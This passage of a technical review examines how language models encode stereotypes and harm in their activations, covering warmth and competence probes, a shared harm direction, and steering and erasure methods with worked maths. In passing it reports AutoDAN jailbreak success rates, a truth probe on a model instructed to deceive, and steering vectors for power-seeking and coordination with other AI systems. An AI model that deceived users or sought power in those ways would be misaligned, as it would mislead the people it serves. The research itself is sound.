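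wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It equals the cosine only if the activations vary equally in every direction, which they rarely do.

The probes' predictions of warmth and competence were also related to the quality of the models' replies, as rated by a larger model. After controlling for the lengths of the message and reply, users who seemed warmer or more competent got higher-rated replies from all three models. Going from a predicted probability of 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.6 to 2.9 for warmth and by 1.4 to 2.5 for competence.

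A single valence axis could produce that pattern, but it could not easily produce the results for hedging, the use of words that express uncertainty. In the same kind of analysis, the expected number of hedging words was 50 to 69% lower at high predicted competence than at low in all three models. Higher predicted warmth went with less hedging in one model, more in another and no reliable change in the third. In the raw averages, however, replies to users predicted to be competent had only slightly fewer hedging words in two of the models, and none of the three differences was statistically significant.

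These links are all correlations. A clear, well-written question may make the user look competent and also be easier to answer without hedging, so the link could appear even if the model doesn't use any impression of the user.

Deas and McKeown also tested for a stereotype about a real group by comparing tweets in African American Language and White Mainstream English. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes gave the African American tweets lower scores on both dimensions. For pairs of texts with the same meaning in both dialects, the difference was much more consistent for competence than for warmth, so the change in dialect didn't simply move the text along a good–bad axis. But the training messages the model wrote for "incompetent" users were full of informal spellings and slang, some of which also occur in African American Language, so the competence probe may have learned to detect informal writing.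 The model's association of informal writing with incompetence is still a bias, but the direction may be less general than the label "competence" suggests.

### Can a model read two dimensions and use one?

High probe accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, also stresses this point. A model could therefore represent warmth and competence separately and still base its output on their sum.

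In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a probe's direction a model uses. They studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "true" or "false" to factual statements. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them separately by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random features.

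Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, probes could recover little about the count from some parts of the middle layers, but altering those parts changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from parts that did not affect the answer. Neither study concerned stereotypes, but there is no obvious reason why probes for warmth and competence would not have the same problems.

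The measured angle between the warmth and competence directions is less informative than it seems. Suppose activations have three entries, and the model's output depends only on the first, which tracks valence. A warmth probe might have the weights (1, 2, 0) and a competence probe (1, 0, 2). Their cosine is 0.2, so they look almost independent. But steering along either one changes the output in the same way, because they differ only in entries that don't affect the output.

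An experiment could detect this by pushing warmth up and competence down by the same amount. In the example, the combined push is (0, 2, −2), which leaves the output unchanged. If a model uses the two dimensions separately, the same push should make its descriptions of a group friendlier but less respectful of the group's ability, as in the stereotype of older people. SCoUT's steering results can't distinguish these cases, because its communal score puts the two kinds of language on one scale. The hedging results favour separate use, but they are correlational and cover only impressions of individual users.

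## Evidence from activations: a single direction for bias or harm

While the studies of warmth and competence looked for two content axes inside models, other researchers have looked for a single direction that covers every kind of harmful or biased text. The strongest evidence for such a direction comes from harmful requests, such as questions about how to make a weapon, rather than stereotypes.

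### One direction for 55 kinds of harmful request

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, studied Llama 3.1 8B using a published set of harmful questions in 55 categories, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each category, they trained a linear probe on the output of the attention heads at each layer to distinguish ten harmful questions from ten ordinary instructions. All 55 probes used the same ten instructions, which came from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests. On held-out data, the probes were about 90% accurate.

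Each layer therefore had 55 vectors of probe weights. To find how many dimensions these vectors need, the researchers calculated their effective rank, K:

K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

The total energy of the vectors is the sum of their squared lengths. σ₁² is the energy along the single direction that captures the most, σ₂² is the energy along the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. K is the smallest number of directions that together capture at least a share τ of the total energy. With τ = 0.95, K was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last, so one direction captured at least 95% of the energy of all 55 probes at each of those layers. The pattern was similar but weaker in Qwen2 7B.

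The researchers then removed directions from the activations at five layers and gave Llama 100 harmful prompts. Removing the dominant direction raised the share of safe responses from 89% to 91%, and so did removing all 55 directions. Steering away from the dominant direction at the best strength made every response safe, but slightly reduced accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, a program that rewrites harmful prompts until a model complies, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering.

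*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) adds to the case for a single direction. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts detected harmful prompts in 12 small models with an average AUC of 0.98. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The direction also worked on benchmarks not used to fit it. When Llorente-Saguer removed the direction from four chat models and fitted a new one, the average AUC fell to 0.60, and in two of the models it was close to 0.5.

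### What the shared baseline adds

A probe's direction depends on both sets of texts that it separates. Suppose each of the 55 probes were a simple difference of means, with hₖ the average activation for category k, h̄ the average of all the hₖ, and b the average for the ten ordinary instructions. Then

wₖ = hₖ − b = (h̄ − b) + (hₖ − h̄)

The first part, h̄ − b, is the same in all 55 probes. It includes harmfulness, if the model represents it, as well as any other consistent difference between the harmful questions and those ten instructions, such as length, phrasing or subject.

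A large shared part can hide many differences. Suppose each of 55 probes is wₖ = 5c + sₖ, where c and the sₖ are vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Each probe has a squared length of 25 + 1 = 26, so the total energy is 55 × 26 = 1,430. The dominant direction holds 55 × 25 + 1 = 1,376 of it, or 96%, so the effective rank at τ = 0.95 is 1. Yet 54 independent differences between the categories remain, each with an energy of 1.

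Subtracting the average probe from every probe would reveal the directions in which they differ. The 5c term cancels, the total energy drops from 1,430 to 54, and 54 directions each hold 1.9% of it. The effective rank at τ = 0.95 rises from 1 to 52. In the difference-of-means version, the subtraction also cancels b, so the answer no longer depends on which harmless prompts the researchers chose. Shah and colleagues did not subtract the mean, so their result shows that the probes have a lot in common, but not how many dimensions separate one kind of harm from another.

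The chance selection of the ten instructions can't explain the whole result. If all 55 categories and the baseline were random samples of the same kind of prompt, each probe would be the difference between two independent noise vectors, one from its category and one from the baseline that all the probes share. The dominant direction would then hold 56/110, or 51%, of the energy, well short of 95%. So the harmful questions probably differ from the ordinary instructions in some consistent way.

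However, that difference need not be harm. The 55 categories include tax planning and retirement planning, and because one direction holds 95% of the energy, the probe for tax planning is probably almost parallel to the probe for racial hate. When the researchers combined the probes and tested them on harmful prompts and maths problems from other datasets, accuracy fell from 90% to an average of 65%. Llorente-Saguer found that punctuation can confound this kind of comparison. In another popular set of harmful prompts, every prompt ended in a full stop, while almost none of the Alpaca prompts ended in punctuation. Punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped it before fitting any directions.

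The remaining differences between the probes may not mean much either. Shah and colleagues clustered the 55 vectors using only the distances between them, which ignores whatever they all share. The clusters matched the dataset's 11 broader categories no better than chance. With only ten questions per category, much of the difference between probes could be noise. Subtracting the mean would probably raise the effective rank a lot, but some of the new dimensions might not correspond to anything the model uses.

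The removal experiment doesn't settle whether one direction matters as much as 55, because neither removal had a clear effect. A change from 89% to 91% is two prompts out of 100.

### What remains after removing the shared direction

Shah and colleagues also found evidence against a single axis. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe for the same category. The new probes were still about 87% accurate. They also resembled one another, with one direction accounting for at least 84% of their energy at every layer. The harmful and ordinary prompts therefore seem to differ along at least two directions that the categories share. But the test was small. Each probe had 20 prompts, so the tenth held out for testing was either two prompts or tokens from prompts also used in training.

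This seems to conflict with the drop in AUC to 0.60 that Llorente-Saguer found, but the result depends on how a researcher summarises a prompt's activations. Llorente-Saguer got 0.60 by taking the largest value of each entry across all the tokens, whereas using only the last token of a prompt in chat format gave 0.78. Both methods gave a fairly concentrated direction, but the two directions were about 73° apart in the chat models, and removing the last-token direction hardly affected detection by the other method.

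A better-controlled experiment looked at what the shared direction leaves out. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic and in a similar form. For example, they paired a request to grow illegal cannabis with a request to grow tomatoes. They had 100 pairs for each of the 11 broader categories, and computed a difference of means v for each one. From another 100 pairs spread across all the categories, they computed a general harm direction g, scaled to length 1. They then kept only the part of each category's vector that is perpendicular to g:

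r = v − (v · g)g

A single harm direction does not capture everything in the category of hate, harassment and violence, which is the closest to stereotyping. If it did, adding that category's r to a model's activations should not make a harmless instruction seem harmful. The researchers added each category's r, at the same strength, while asking three models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. The vectors for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three. In Qwen2.5 7B, the hate vector raised the share of "harmful" answers by 60.6 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the illegal activity vector.

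It may be missing hostility in general. One of the hate pairs contrasts a post that mocks an ethnic group as subhuman with a post that celebrates the group's contributions, so the two prompts differ in valence as well as harm. The hate vector changed Qwen's judgements but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless requests.

Park and colleagues also found that most of these vectors, when added at one layer, moved the activations at later layers towards the general harm direction. Random perpendicular vectors did so less. Category-specific directions can therefore contribute to a shared direction at later layers, and a model might have several directions for harm at one layer and something closer to a single direction at another.

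### Harmful requests are not stereotypes

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which could encourage a common harm signal, but that signal would not necessarily cover stereotypes. For example, "Older people are kind but forgetful" is a stereotype, but it is not a request, and a safety filter would have little reason to block it. Some harmful requests, such as asking for help with a fake invoice, involve no social group.

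Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, provide some evidence that a harm direction captures social stereotypes poorly. They fitted a harm direction at each layer and tracked how far prompts moved along it from layer to layer. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, first scored clearly as harmful around layer 7, and their scores rose in 83% of the steps between layers. Prompts with social stereotypes first scored clearly as harmful only around layer 19, and their scores rose in 58% of the steps, compared with about 50% expected from random movement.

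### Directions from biased and neutral sentences

Dubey's direction separating stereotyped from neutral sentences in gpt2-large is more relevant to the question because its sentences concern social groups. But the probe's perfect score doesn't show which difference between the two sets it detected. The AUC was already 0.96 at layer 5 of 36, which suggests that fairly superficial cues may be enough to separate them.

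Emotional tone alone could produce such a score, because an insult to a group is usually more emotional than a report that an engineer solved a problem. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes separated emotional from neutral text with an AUC of at least 0.999 in every model tested, even when the emotional text contained no emotion words.

A near-perfect score is also a poor measure of how strongly a model represents a distinction. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes that detect which group a text is about, for example by telling "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor". Let s be the distance between the two groups' average activations, measured in units of the scatter within each group. If every text mentions a group, the best possible AUC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is already 0.998 at s = 4, so it is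 barely higher at s = 40.

The score also depends heavily on the test texts. If only a fraction α of the texts mention a group and the groups are far apart, the best AUC is about 1 − (1 − α)²/2, because the probe performs at chance only when neither text in a pair mentions a group. With α = 0.3, the best AUC for the same model is 0.76. Hai and Li found this pattern in six models for gender, race, religion and age. A probe that scores perfectly on sentences written for the test may therefore do much worse on ordinary text.

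Dubey also steered the model with the difference between the neutral and stereotyped averages, but the only evidence that this worked is three example completions. For the prompt "Men should always be the ones who", the steered completion still included "the women should always allow the men to start". Another was barely coherent. Dubey reports no comparison with a random vector, which might have disrupted the stereotyped completions just as well.

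Using more closely matched texts removes some of these problems but can create others. Tumurchuluun and colleagues used the same context and question in both sets of texts, and appended either the factual answer or the stereotyped one. This controls for topic, but the context always contradicted the stereotyped answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting a wrong answer rather than a stereotype.

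D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, compared stereotypes with their opposites in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. In one pair, the stereotype (Ethiopians are good at distance running) is more flattering than the alternative (they are unathletic). Pairs like this make it harder for a probe to rely on valence. Setting the neurons that contributed most to a nonlinear probe to zero hardly changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. This suggests that changing those neurons isn't an effective way to control stereotyping, but it doesn't show how many directions would be needed.

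### Several dimensions in models that grade answers

*Inside the Unfair Judge* counts dimensions in more detail, but for a different kind of bias. The researchers asked models to score answers from 1 to 10, then added irrelevant cues, such as a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful. One cue, about social identity, attributed the answer to a member of a negatively perceived group, such as "an extremist". For answers whose scores changed by at least two points, they measured the shift each cue caused in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and applied PCA to these shifts, separately for each kind of cue.

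The main axis explained 39 to 47% of the variance, the first three components together explained 71 to 79%, and the first five about 83 to 89%. For most cues, even ten components did not reach the 95% threshold that Shah and colleagues used.

These figures are not directly comparable with an effective rank of 1. Shah and colleagues compared average directions for different kinds of harm and kept what they had in common. The judge study took individual answers with the same kind of cue, subtracted their average shift, and compared what remained. If a cue moved every answer by the same large amount in one direction, plus a little noise, this PCA would describe only the noise. A low figure for the first component therefore doesn't prove that one vector would work badly.

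Steering gives a more direct test of how much the biases have in common. The researchers added a vector for each cue to the activations for clean answers and measured how many points the distribution of scores moved. They then repeated this with vectors for other cues and with random vectors of the same length.

| Cue | Variance explained by the first component | Shift from its own vector | Average shift from other cues' vectors | Average shift from random vectors |
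|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | 47% | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| The author belongs to a disliked group | 44% | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| The answer's sources look doubtful | 42% | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Vectors for other cues had about 40% of the effect of the matching vector and several times the effect of random vectors, so the biases seem partly shared and partly specific to each cue. However, all three cues lower scores, so the shared part could be a direction for giving low scores rather than for bias.

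The random vectors matter because steering can work across categories even without a shared axis. *CogBias* (2026) describes steering against four families of cognitive bias, which are errors of reasoning rather than social prejudices. Vectors lowered the bias score by 0.14 on average within their own family and by 0.13 in other families. Vectors perpendicular to the learned ones worked about as well, so the effect probably came from disturbing the model in general rather than from a common bias direction. Shah and colleagues don't report this kind of control for their steering results.

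The overlap between bias directions can also vary between models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares 25 directions for seven biases in which a cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, sways a model's answer. Directions for different biases had an average cosine of 0.07 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 in Qwen 2.5 7B. If n vectors have equal length and each pair has cosine r, their dominant direction accounts for (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the energy. For seven biases, that would be about 20% in Llama and 43% in Qwen, far below the 95% for harmful requests.

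*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) measures how many dimensions gender bias spans in static word vectors. It applies PCA to the differences between pairs of words that are male and female by definition. The first component dominates, and removing it eliminates most of the bias measured by projection onto a gender direction. But gendered words' associations with other words, such as those for careers and family, persist across several further components.

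## Steering experiments: one vector or several

Probes and PCA can suggest how many directions a model uses for stereotypes. Steering tests more directly whether one vector is enough to change them, and simple geometry shows when one vector can be enough.

### What adding a vector changes

Suppose an engineer adds α times a unit vector v to an activation h. The activation's position on another axis u, also of length 1, becomes

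(h + αv) · u = h · u + α cos(u, v)

Steering along one axis shifts the position on another axis, u, by α times the cosine between them. With a cosine of 0.3 and α = 2, the shift is 0.6. If the axes are perpendicular, there is no shift. The spillover between scales in the embedding matrix followed this rule.

To prevent the shift, the engineer can subtract the part of v that points along u:

v⊥ = v − cos(u, v) u

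Adding αv⊥ leaves the position on u unchanged but moves the position on v by only α(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between u and v. The loss is 9% at c = 0.3 and 76% at c = 0.87, where getting the same movement along v requires an α about four times as large.

Subtracting valence can also change what the warmth vector means. In the toy example from the start, warmth is (1, 0), valence is (0.71, 0.71), and their cosine is 0.71. Subtracting the valence part from warmth leaves (0.5, −0.5), which points towards warmer and less competent. An engineer who used this vector to make a group seem warmer without making it seem better overall would push the group towards the stereotype of older people. The subtraction is correct, because if valence is the sum of warmth and competence, a group can gain warmth at the same valence only by losing competence.

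### One vector moves every group alike

A constant vector has another limitation. The table illustrates it by adding the valence vector (0.71, 0.71) to each of the four idealised groups from the stereotype content model.

| Group | Before (warmth, competence) | After a push towards "better" |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | (1, −1) | (1.71, −0.29) |
| The rich | (−1, 1) | (−0.29, 1.71) |
| The poor | (−1, −1) | (−0.29, −0.29) |
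| The middle class | (1, 1) | (1.71, 1.71) |

Older people now seem even warmer. Their competence has risen, but so has everyone else's, so it is still 2 points below that of the rich. Adding any constant vector leaves the differences between groups unchanged, because (h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂. The engineer would have to add (0, 2) to move older people to the middle class's original position, but (2, 0) to move the rich there.

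Adding a constant vector preserves the differences between groups at that layer, but later layers can shrink or enlarge them. When *SCoUT* steered reviews of professors, for example, the gap between groups nearly doubled at one strength and barely changed at the opposite one. A constant vector may therefore narrow a gap in the output, but the geometry gives no reason to expect it. Consistent with this, *DSO*, an Apple paper on models that process images and text, observes that current steering methods struggle when the goal is equal outcomes across groups.

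### Scaling the push to each input

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used a push that depends on the input:

h′ = h + λ(h · v)v

Steering changes an input's position on v from p to (1 + λ)p, so the gap between any two inputs on that axis changes by the same factor. A λ of −0.5 halves the gap, −1 removes it and −2 reverses it. Setting λ to −1 is the same as erasing one dimension at that layer.

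This closes gaps only on the chosen axis. Older people and the rich are both at 0 on valence, so scaling valence doesn't move them, however large λ is. Scaling competence by −1 moves all four groups to a competence of 0 and doesn't change their warmth. An engineer who assumed a single good–bad axis would therefore miss the mixed stereotypes.

Cyberey and colleagues tested the method on gender in eight models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each model read a sentence about a person and named the person's gender. The bias score was the root mean square of the difference between the probabilities of female and male words. To build the vector, the researchers gave more weight to sentences that produced a larger difference, and measured activations relative to those of neutral sentences. With λ = −1 at a single layer, the score fell in every model, but by very different amounts.

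| Model | No steering | Difference of means | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

A single direction can carry a lot of gender information. However, the researchers replaced explicitly gendered words in only half of the sentences. Most of the others stated the person's gender, so a score near zero means that the model's output hardly reflected it. The method therefore removed correct information along with stereotypes, as the edit to Llama 2's pronouns did.

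The scaling also assumes that 0 is the neutral position. Suppose neutral sentences are at 3, with higher values more female. Two sentences at 5 and 1 then lean equally far in opposite directions. With λ = −1, both move to 0, which closes the gap but leaves both on the male side. To avoid this, the engineer can scale the distance from 3 instead.

When Cyberey and colleagues applied the vector from Qwen-1.8B to a different task, filling in missing pronouns, most of the new sentences fell above 0 on it, and steering under-corrected those that had leaned male. Subtracting the average activation of a third of the new sentences made the steering more effective. Even if the axis carries over to a new task, its neutral point may need to be measured again.

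### Nine vectors and their average

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) compared one vector per category with a shared vector. They used BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for QA), whose multiple-choice questions include a "can't answer" option. In one question, the police stopped a car with David Li and Timothy Schneider in it, and the model has to answer who was driving.

For each of nine categories, such as age, race and religion, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which one told the model to be, for example, extremely inclusive and the other extremely bigoted. The category's vector was the first principal component of the differences between the two sets of activations. For each category, the researchers used a search program to try 50 combinations of instruction, word pair, questions, number of pairs and steering strength, and find the one with the highest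 accuracy on that category's BBQ questions. They also averaged the nine vectors into one. The table gives the accuracy for each approach, averaged over the nine categories.

| Model | No steering | Category's own vector | Average of the nine vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.0% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.6% | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The averaged vector beat the category's own vector in 19 of 27 comparisons, which would be surprising if each category had its own axis. If nine unit vectors have an average cosine of 0.3 with one another, adding their average moves an activation only (1 + 8 × 0.3)/9 = 0.38 times as far along any one of them as adding that vector itself. Averaging mostly preserves what the vectors share, so the shared part seems to produce much of the steering effect. However, a larger multiplier could also make up for the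 smaller movement.

Tests on combined categories also suggest that the steering vectors don't behave like corrections for particular categories. On questions about both race and socioeconomic status, Mistral's accuracy without steering was 55.7%. All nine vectors raised it, but the race vector (62.3%) and the socioeconomic vector (65.6%) helped least, while the nationality vector (69.2%) helped most. On questions about race and gender, the disability vector worked best.

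The cosine similarity between the vectors varied by layer. In Mistral, the gender and sexuality vectors were most similar in the middle layers, as were the race and nationality vectors. Related categories therefore have related vectors. But the prompts used to create all nine vectors had similar instructions, so some of the similarity may come from the contrast between words such as "inclusive" and "bigoted".

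### Less stereotyping or more "can't answer"?

The vectors may all make the model more likely to abstain. In the example that Siddique and colleagues give, Llama first answered that David Li was driving, and steering changed the answer to "can't answer", which is correct because the question doesn't establish who was driving. But a model that abstained more on every question would also improve on questions like this one.

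Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the context gives the answer to only half of them. On the other half, the correct response is to abstain. A model gets 40 of the answerable questions and 20 of the unanswerable ones right, so its accuracy is 60%. Steering then makes it abstain more often, and it gets 30 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions right. Its accuracy rises to 70%, even though it now misses 10 more answerable questions. When it does choose a person, it may rely on stereotypes as much as before.

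The prompts that produced the vectors don't mention abstaining, but the search program chose among them by BBQ accuracy, so it would have favoured any direction that led to more correct abstentions. Siddique and colleagues report a single accuracy for both kinds of question, so we can't separate the two effects. On general-knowledge questions, the averaged vector lowered Mistral's accuracy from 50.3% to 46.6% and raised Llama's from 52.9% to 58.1%. Those questions have little to do with stereotypes, so the vector probably also affects how the models handle multiple-choice questions.

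Steering with a single vector computed from all the pairs lowered accuracy on the full benchmark from 53.6% to 40.5% in Mistral and from 75.9% to 69.5% in Llama. This result is also hard to explain if a shared bias axis dominates the prompts. Evidently, the pooled pairs did not vary most along the direction that improved the answers.

Siddique and colleagues don't report a comparison with random vectors. Li and colleagues, whose contrast direction often made a model abstain, compared it with random directions on BBQ. For age, their direction lowered the rate of stereotyped answers by 0.030, while random directions hardly changed it. For religion, their direction was indistinguishable from random ones. Moving the intervention from layer 18 to layer 22 also tripled its effect on the preference between the two groups. A small gain in one category at one layer is therefore weak evidence of a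 bias axis.

### Individual features in Claude 3 Sonnet

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), steered Claude 3 Sonnet with individual features, which are much narrower directions. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias or politics from millions and added each one at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's general knowledge hardly suffered between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

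One feature responded to discussions of gender bias but not necessarily to text about age. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Similarly, a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

This is evidence against neatly separate category axes, at least when engineers choose the axes by what text activates them. A feature's label describes that text, but increasing the feature may have a different effect than the label suggests. All 29 features had some link to bias or politics, so the experiment doesn't show how much an unrelated feature would have changed the same scores.

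Two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", reduced bias in all nine of the BBQ categories tested. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%. Both features seem to represent a way of answering rather than a belief about any group. Part of the effect could come from the model abstaining more often. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy, but the multiple-perspectives feature did not, so it is less likely to have caused widespread abstention on settled questions.

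If this interpretation is right, one vector can reduce many biases even if stereotypes don't share an axis, because it could make a model more cautious about using any of them. Anthropic also found in preliminary tests on political questions that prompt instructions had effects and side effects roughly comparable to those of steering, so changing how a model answers in general may not require access to its activations.

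### Category axes in decisions about people

Other researchers have steered along category axes to find out whether a decision depends on gender or race. The first equation in this section applies here too. If u is the direction a loan decision depends on and v is the gender axis, steering along v changes the decision in proportion to cos(u, v). The cosine should be near zero if the decision doesn't depend on gender.

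*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* used this test on simulated court cases, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. The researchers removed or neutralised explicit gender and race labels, set each activation to the neutral point of the axis, and then moved it in both directions along the axis. In Llama 3.1 8B's credit decisions, changing the stated gender from male to female changed the predicted probability of bad credit by 0.7 percentage points, while steering towards "female" lowered it by about 5 points per unit of steering strength.

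The larger effect was not just an artefact of steering. When gender was not stated but applicants had first names that belong almost entirely to one gender, those with female names scored 4.3 points lower. This gap and the steering effect are on different scales, but they have the same sign, and both suggest a dependence on gender that did not show up with explicit labels.

Steering with the gender vector also had little effect on the rest of the credit decision. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the model's predictions came from each of the five most important other variables, such as credit history. Steering changed none of these shares by more than 0.01. In Qwen 2.5, the five variables included the applicant's age. This result contrasts with the one for the gender feature in Claude, but the tests measure different things. An age variable can keep the same importance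 even if the model's predictions become less favorable for everyone.

The race results show why it matters how researchers build the axis. Steering towards the Black end raised conviction rates in all four models tested on court cases. But when the prompt described the speaker as Black, conviction rates were 6 to 15 points lower than when it described the speaker as White. Safety training may have taught the models to respond carefully to an explicit label but not to dialect, which the steering vectors came from. A second vector, built from texts written by people as members of different racial groups, had a cosine similarity of 0.58 to 0.84 with the first. It also raised conviction rates, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one set of texts.

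*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) found that race vectors learned on one dataset reduced unfairness on another in most settings. This suggests that several tasks can share a race axis. The vectors worked less well when a language model had written the altered versions of each case. The researchers also suggest that changing only the attribute can produce unrealistic cases, and that the vector then captures what makes them unrealistic as well.

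### A push in one direction may work better than its opposite

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names. Yet the average difference between its activations for the two groups of applications grew through almost all the layers.

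The researchers then added multiples of that difference to 32 applications with White names that Gemma had approved. In some middle layers, a strong push towards the Black average turned nearly all the approvals into rejections. For rejected applications with Black names, the opposite push produced few approvals. Vectors built from two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect, so the result probably isn't due to changing names in general.

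However, the researchers needed steering strengths of up to 40, meaning 40 times the actual average difference between the groups. That difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so the largest pushes were about 40% of the activations' size. The experiment shows that the direction can influence decisions, but Gemma's activations may never move that far along it when the model processes a real application.

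The one-sided effect could also occur without a one-sided bias. Suppose approved applications are 1 point above the approval threshold and rejected ones are 4 points below it. Shifting them all down 2 points would reverse every approval, but shifting them up 2 points would reverse no rejections. Gemma rejected almost three-quarters of the applications, many with low credit scores, so some of the asymmetry may come from their distance from the threshold. Comparing applications equally far from the threshold would show whether it does.

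In Qwen 2.5 14B, the asymmetry was reversed, and steering worked best on applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering mostly made the output incoherent. A sign or strength that works in one model therefore may not work in another.

### Steering two traits at once

If stereotypes have several content axes, an engineer has to steer along more than one. Ogasawara and colleagues studied how pairs of steering vectors for traits of the model's own behaviour interfere with each other. In their work, warmth means a warm tone towards the user, so the results concern steering with pairs of vectors rather than stereotypes of groups.

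They replaced the usual push with a target position. For a single axis, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

where t is the target. This removes the input's own position, as erasure does, and then adds the same amount to every input. All inputs end up at t, so differences between them on that axis disappear. On a two-choice version of BBQ, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the correct answer 59.5% of the time without steering, 59.0% with a constant push and 72.0% with a target position.

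When two axes overlap, setting an activation's position on the second changes its position on the first. To prevent this, the researchers described each activation by how much of each vector it contains, like the warmth and competence coordinates for word vectors, and set both amounts together. They tested this on five traits from questions about AI risk. The vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems had a cosine of 0.87. The table shows the standard deviation of the score for one trait as the researchers changed the other.

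| Method | Power, while steering coordination | Average over highly correlated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding both vectors | 2.17 | 1.51 |
| Setting positions, measured trait first | 1.49 | 0.98 |
| Setting positions, measured trait last | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Setting both amounts together | 1.11 | 0.83 |

Setting positions one after the other protects the last trait from interference but not the earlier one. Setting both together treats them equally, but more than half of the original interference remains. Much of the improvement comes from setting target positions rather than from the new coordinates. The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness were almost perpendicular, yet setting positions still reduced the variation in wealth-seeking from 0.57 to about 0.22, with or without the new coordinates.

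The new coordinates can't remove overlap when steering simply adds a vector. Adding 1 to the amount of vector v changes the activation by exactly v, with or without the new coordinates, so the activation's projection on the other axis still changes by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The amount of the other vector stays fixed, but the model's later layers may respond to the projection instead.

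The training texts also limit what steering can separate. Ogasawara and colleagues wanted a model that was warm without being sycophantic, but very few of their examples had that combination. Researchers who wanted to separate warmth from competence would similarly need many texts about groups that are high on one and low on the other.

### Choosing vectors, signs and strengths

The four candidate answers lead to different recipes.

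| If stereotypes lie on | Vectors | Sign | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared axis | One | The same for every stereotype | Scaled to how stereotyped the input is |
| One axis per category | One for each category | Depends on which group the input leans towards | Set by the distance from that category's neutral point |
| A few content axes | One for each kind of content | Differs between groups | Chosen for all the axes together |
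| Many dimensions | Many | Chosen separately for each | Limited by the total damage to the model |

For content axes, the signs follow from the stereotype. Older people need more competence, and the rich need more warmth. The strengths are less obvious when the axes overlap. Suppose warmth and competence have a cosine of 0.5, and an engineer wants to raise the position on competence by 1 without changing the position on warmth. If a is the amount of the warmth vector and b the amount of the competence vector, then

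a + 0.5b = 0

0.5a + b = 1

The solution is a = −0.67 and b = 1.33. The value of a is negative because the engineer has to push away from warmth to cancel the warmth that comes with competence. For the rich, who need more warmth, the two values are swapped. A system that applied these corrections would also have to recognise which group a text is about, so it would probably need category axes too.

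If stereotyping has many dimensions, the main problem for steering becomes the total size of the correction. Moving an activation by 1 along each of n perpendicular axes takes a vector of length √n, so 25 such corrections together require a vector five times as long as one correction does. Steering a single feature in Claude 3 Sonnet worked only within a limited range of strengths, and small corrections added together could exceed a similar limit.

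## Erasure methods: how many dimensions must be removed

Steering moves activations along a direction, whereas erasure gives every text the same position on it. To erase a unit vector v from an activation x, an engineer subtracts the part of x that points along v:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

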